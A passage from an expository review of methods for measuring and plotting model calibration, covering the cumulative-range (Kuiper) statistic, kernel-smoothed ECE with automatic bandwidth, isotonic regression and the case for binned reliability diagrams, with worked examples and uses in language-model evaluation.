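The usual summary is the range of the curve, its highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting height of 0. This range, called the Kuiper statistic or ECCE-R, equals the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of answers. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) shows that the range is the same wherever the sum starts, so it treats both ends of the confidence scale alike.

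In the example, the range is 0.012 + 0.0135 = 0.0255, which lies between the ECEs from equal-width and equal-frequency bins. If a model is overconfident everywhere, the range equals the lower bound on the ECE. But the range can understate errors that change direction often. If ten groups of 100 answers had gaps alternating between +5 and −5 points, the ECE would be 0.05 but the range would be only 0.005.

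For a calibrated model the curve is a random walk, and Tygert warns that short stretches of a random walk often seem to drift. To show the scale of the noise, he draws a triangle at the origin with a height of

√(Σ cⱼ(1 − cⱼ)) / N,

where cⱼ is the confidence of answer j. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the range of a calibrated model averages about 1.6 times this height in large samples. In the example, the height is 0.0070 and the range is 3.6 times that, which would happen by chance in about 1 in 1,000 tests.

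That figure greatly understates the evidence at high confidence, because most of the noise in the triangle comes from the less confident answers. For the 300 answers above 0.99, the same formula gives 0.0012, and the curve drops by 18 times that amount. Anyone using the method to check high confidence should therefore also compute the noise for that part of the curve.

### Kernel smoothing

A third method replaces the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of t, it averages the marks of all the answers and gives more weight to those with confidence near t:

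estimated accuracy at t = Σ K(t, cᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ K(t, cᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the mark of answer i, and the kernel K is a bell curve centred on t. Its standard deviation σ, called the bandwidth, determines how far from t an answer can be and still count. Choosing a bandwidth is much like choosing a bin width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* includes two smoothed measures, one with a bandwidth of 0.08 and the other with 0.01.

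Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, propose a rule that sets the bandwidth from the data. They smooth the differences between marks and confidences, yᵢ − cᵢ, and integrate the absolute value of the result:

smECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/N) Σ K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ) | dt.

This score never rises as σ grows, because wider smoothing lets more opposite errors cancel. The score therefore equals the bandwidth σ at exactly one value, which serves as both the reported error and the diagram's bandwidth. *V-ECE* (2026) computes this value by placing the differences on a grid of 1,024 points and narrowing down σ in 40 steps.

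Błasiok and Nakkiran argue that some smoothing is necessary even with unlimited data, because tiny changes in confidence can make the ordinary ECE jump. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 0.95 confidence and 190 are right. If answers are grouped by their exact confidence, the ECE is 0. Moving the right answers to 0.9501 and the wrong ones to 0.9499 would raise it to 0.095, although no user would notice the difference. The smoothed score would hardly change. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smoothed score always lies between half the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model and twice the square root of that distance. This guarantee is loose, since a distance of 0.01 allows any score from 0.005 to 0.2.

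In the 1,000-answer example, the score and the bandwidth are both about 0.028. At a confidence of 0.995, the smoothed accuracy is about 0.936, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 to 5.9 points. The bandwidth is wider than the range from 0.98 to 1, so the average at 0.995 also includes many answers from the more accurate groups at 0.97 and 0.98.

Smoothing confidence values near 1 with an ordinary bell curve puts some of their weight above 1, outside the possible range. If the values are evenly spread, this cuts the estimated density of answers at 1 to about half what it should be. Błasiok and Nakkiran correct this by reflecting the weight above 1 back into the range.

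Reflection doesn't fully correct the accuracy curve, because the average at confidence 1 can only use answers from below 1. If a perfectly calibrated model has evenly spread confidence values, its smoothed accuracy at 1 is about 1 − 0.8σ. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the curve ends 4 points below the diagonal, so the model looks overconfident. In the 1,000-answer example, this effect accounts for about 1 of the 5.9 points. Plotting smoothed accuracy against smoothed confidence, computed with the same weights, would remove this effect, for the same reason that bins should be plotted at their mean confidence.

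Błasiok and Nakkiran show that their approach also works when distances are measured in log-odds, which may suit high confidence better because it puts 0.99 and 0.999 much further apart.

### Use on language models

Language-model researchers have started to use these methods, though *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists the ECE and the binned diagram among the standard tools. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws kernel-smoothed diagrams but fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 instead of using the automatic rule, so its curves could show some false overconfidence at confidence levels close to 1.

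*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the smoothed score alongside a ten-bin ECE. Its printed formula takes the absolute value of each answer's difference before averaging, so opposite errors can't cancel. This is probably a misprint, because the formula as written would give about 0.18 to a perfectly calibrated model that always states 0.9. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes the smoothed score as more precise than the ECE but says it has the same major drawbacks, and proposes a measure that also rewards informative confidence.

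The cumulative range is popular in work on language models that grade other models' answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) prefers it to the ECE as the more stable measure, and multiplies each difference by the confidence to give high-confidence answers more weight. This weighting has little effect among high-confidence answers, because an answer at 0.995 counts only 8% more than one at 0.92. Although the method needs no bins, the analyst still has to choose whether to weight the differences.

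*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) divides the range by the expected noise within each group of answers and each band of confidence, then reports the largest result. This can detect a problem confined to the highest confidences. For the 1,000 answers, a separate band above 0.99 would give 18 instead of 3.6.

Isotonic regression seems to be used more often to correct language models' confidence than to draw diagrams. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), isotonic regression fitted on 1,000 examples cut the ECE of DeepSeek-V3.2's verbalized confidence from 0.534 to 0.033 on a task about emotion in text. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve, reached 0.028. Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which can be a limitation. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability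 Bounds* (2026) notes that it can't capture a relationship that changes direction, and uses a more flexible curve by default.

### The case for bins

Bins remain popular partly because they are easy to read. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest that researchers keep using the binned ECE because they can see it directly in the diagram. A bin also gives a result that anyone can check by hand, for example that 276 of 300 answers with a mean confidence of 99.5% were right. A reader of a cumulative plot has to work out the gap between confidence and accuracy from a slope, and a point on a smoothed curve doesn't correspond to a definite set of answers.

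Binned results are often close to the alternatives. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared the binned ECE of image classifiers with a smoothed version and found that the two followed each other closely. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) reports that its smoothed diagram mostly agrees with its binned one. In theory, the squared error of equal-frequency bins shrinks at the same rate as CORP's if the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, although CORP did better in the simulations.

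Analysts can tune their bins, which is a serious objection to binned diagrams. They can address it by fixing the binning rule before seeing the results, or by publishing each answer's confidence and whether it was correct so that others can redraw the diagram. When most of a model's confidences are near 1, a cumulative plot is a good check on the chosen bins. If the plot's slope changes sharply inside a bin, that bin is too wide.

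None of these methods is needed when a model's confidence takes only a few different values. The published version of *Smooth ECE* (2024) recommends one bin per value in such cases and gives the example of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. Plotting one point per value keeps the answers at 95% separate from those at 100%, whereas smoothing would blend them, and isotonic regression would merge them if accuracy were lower at 100% than at 95%.
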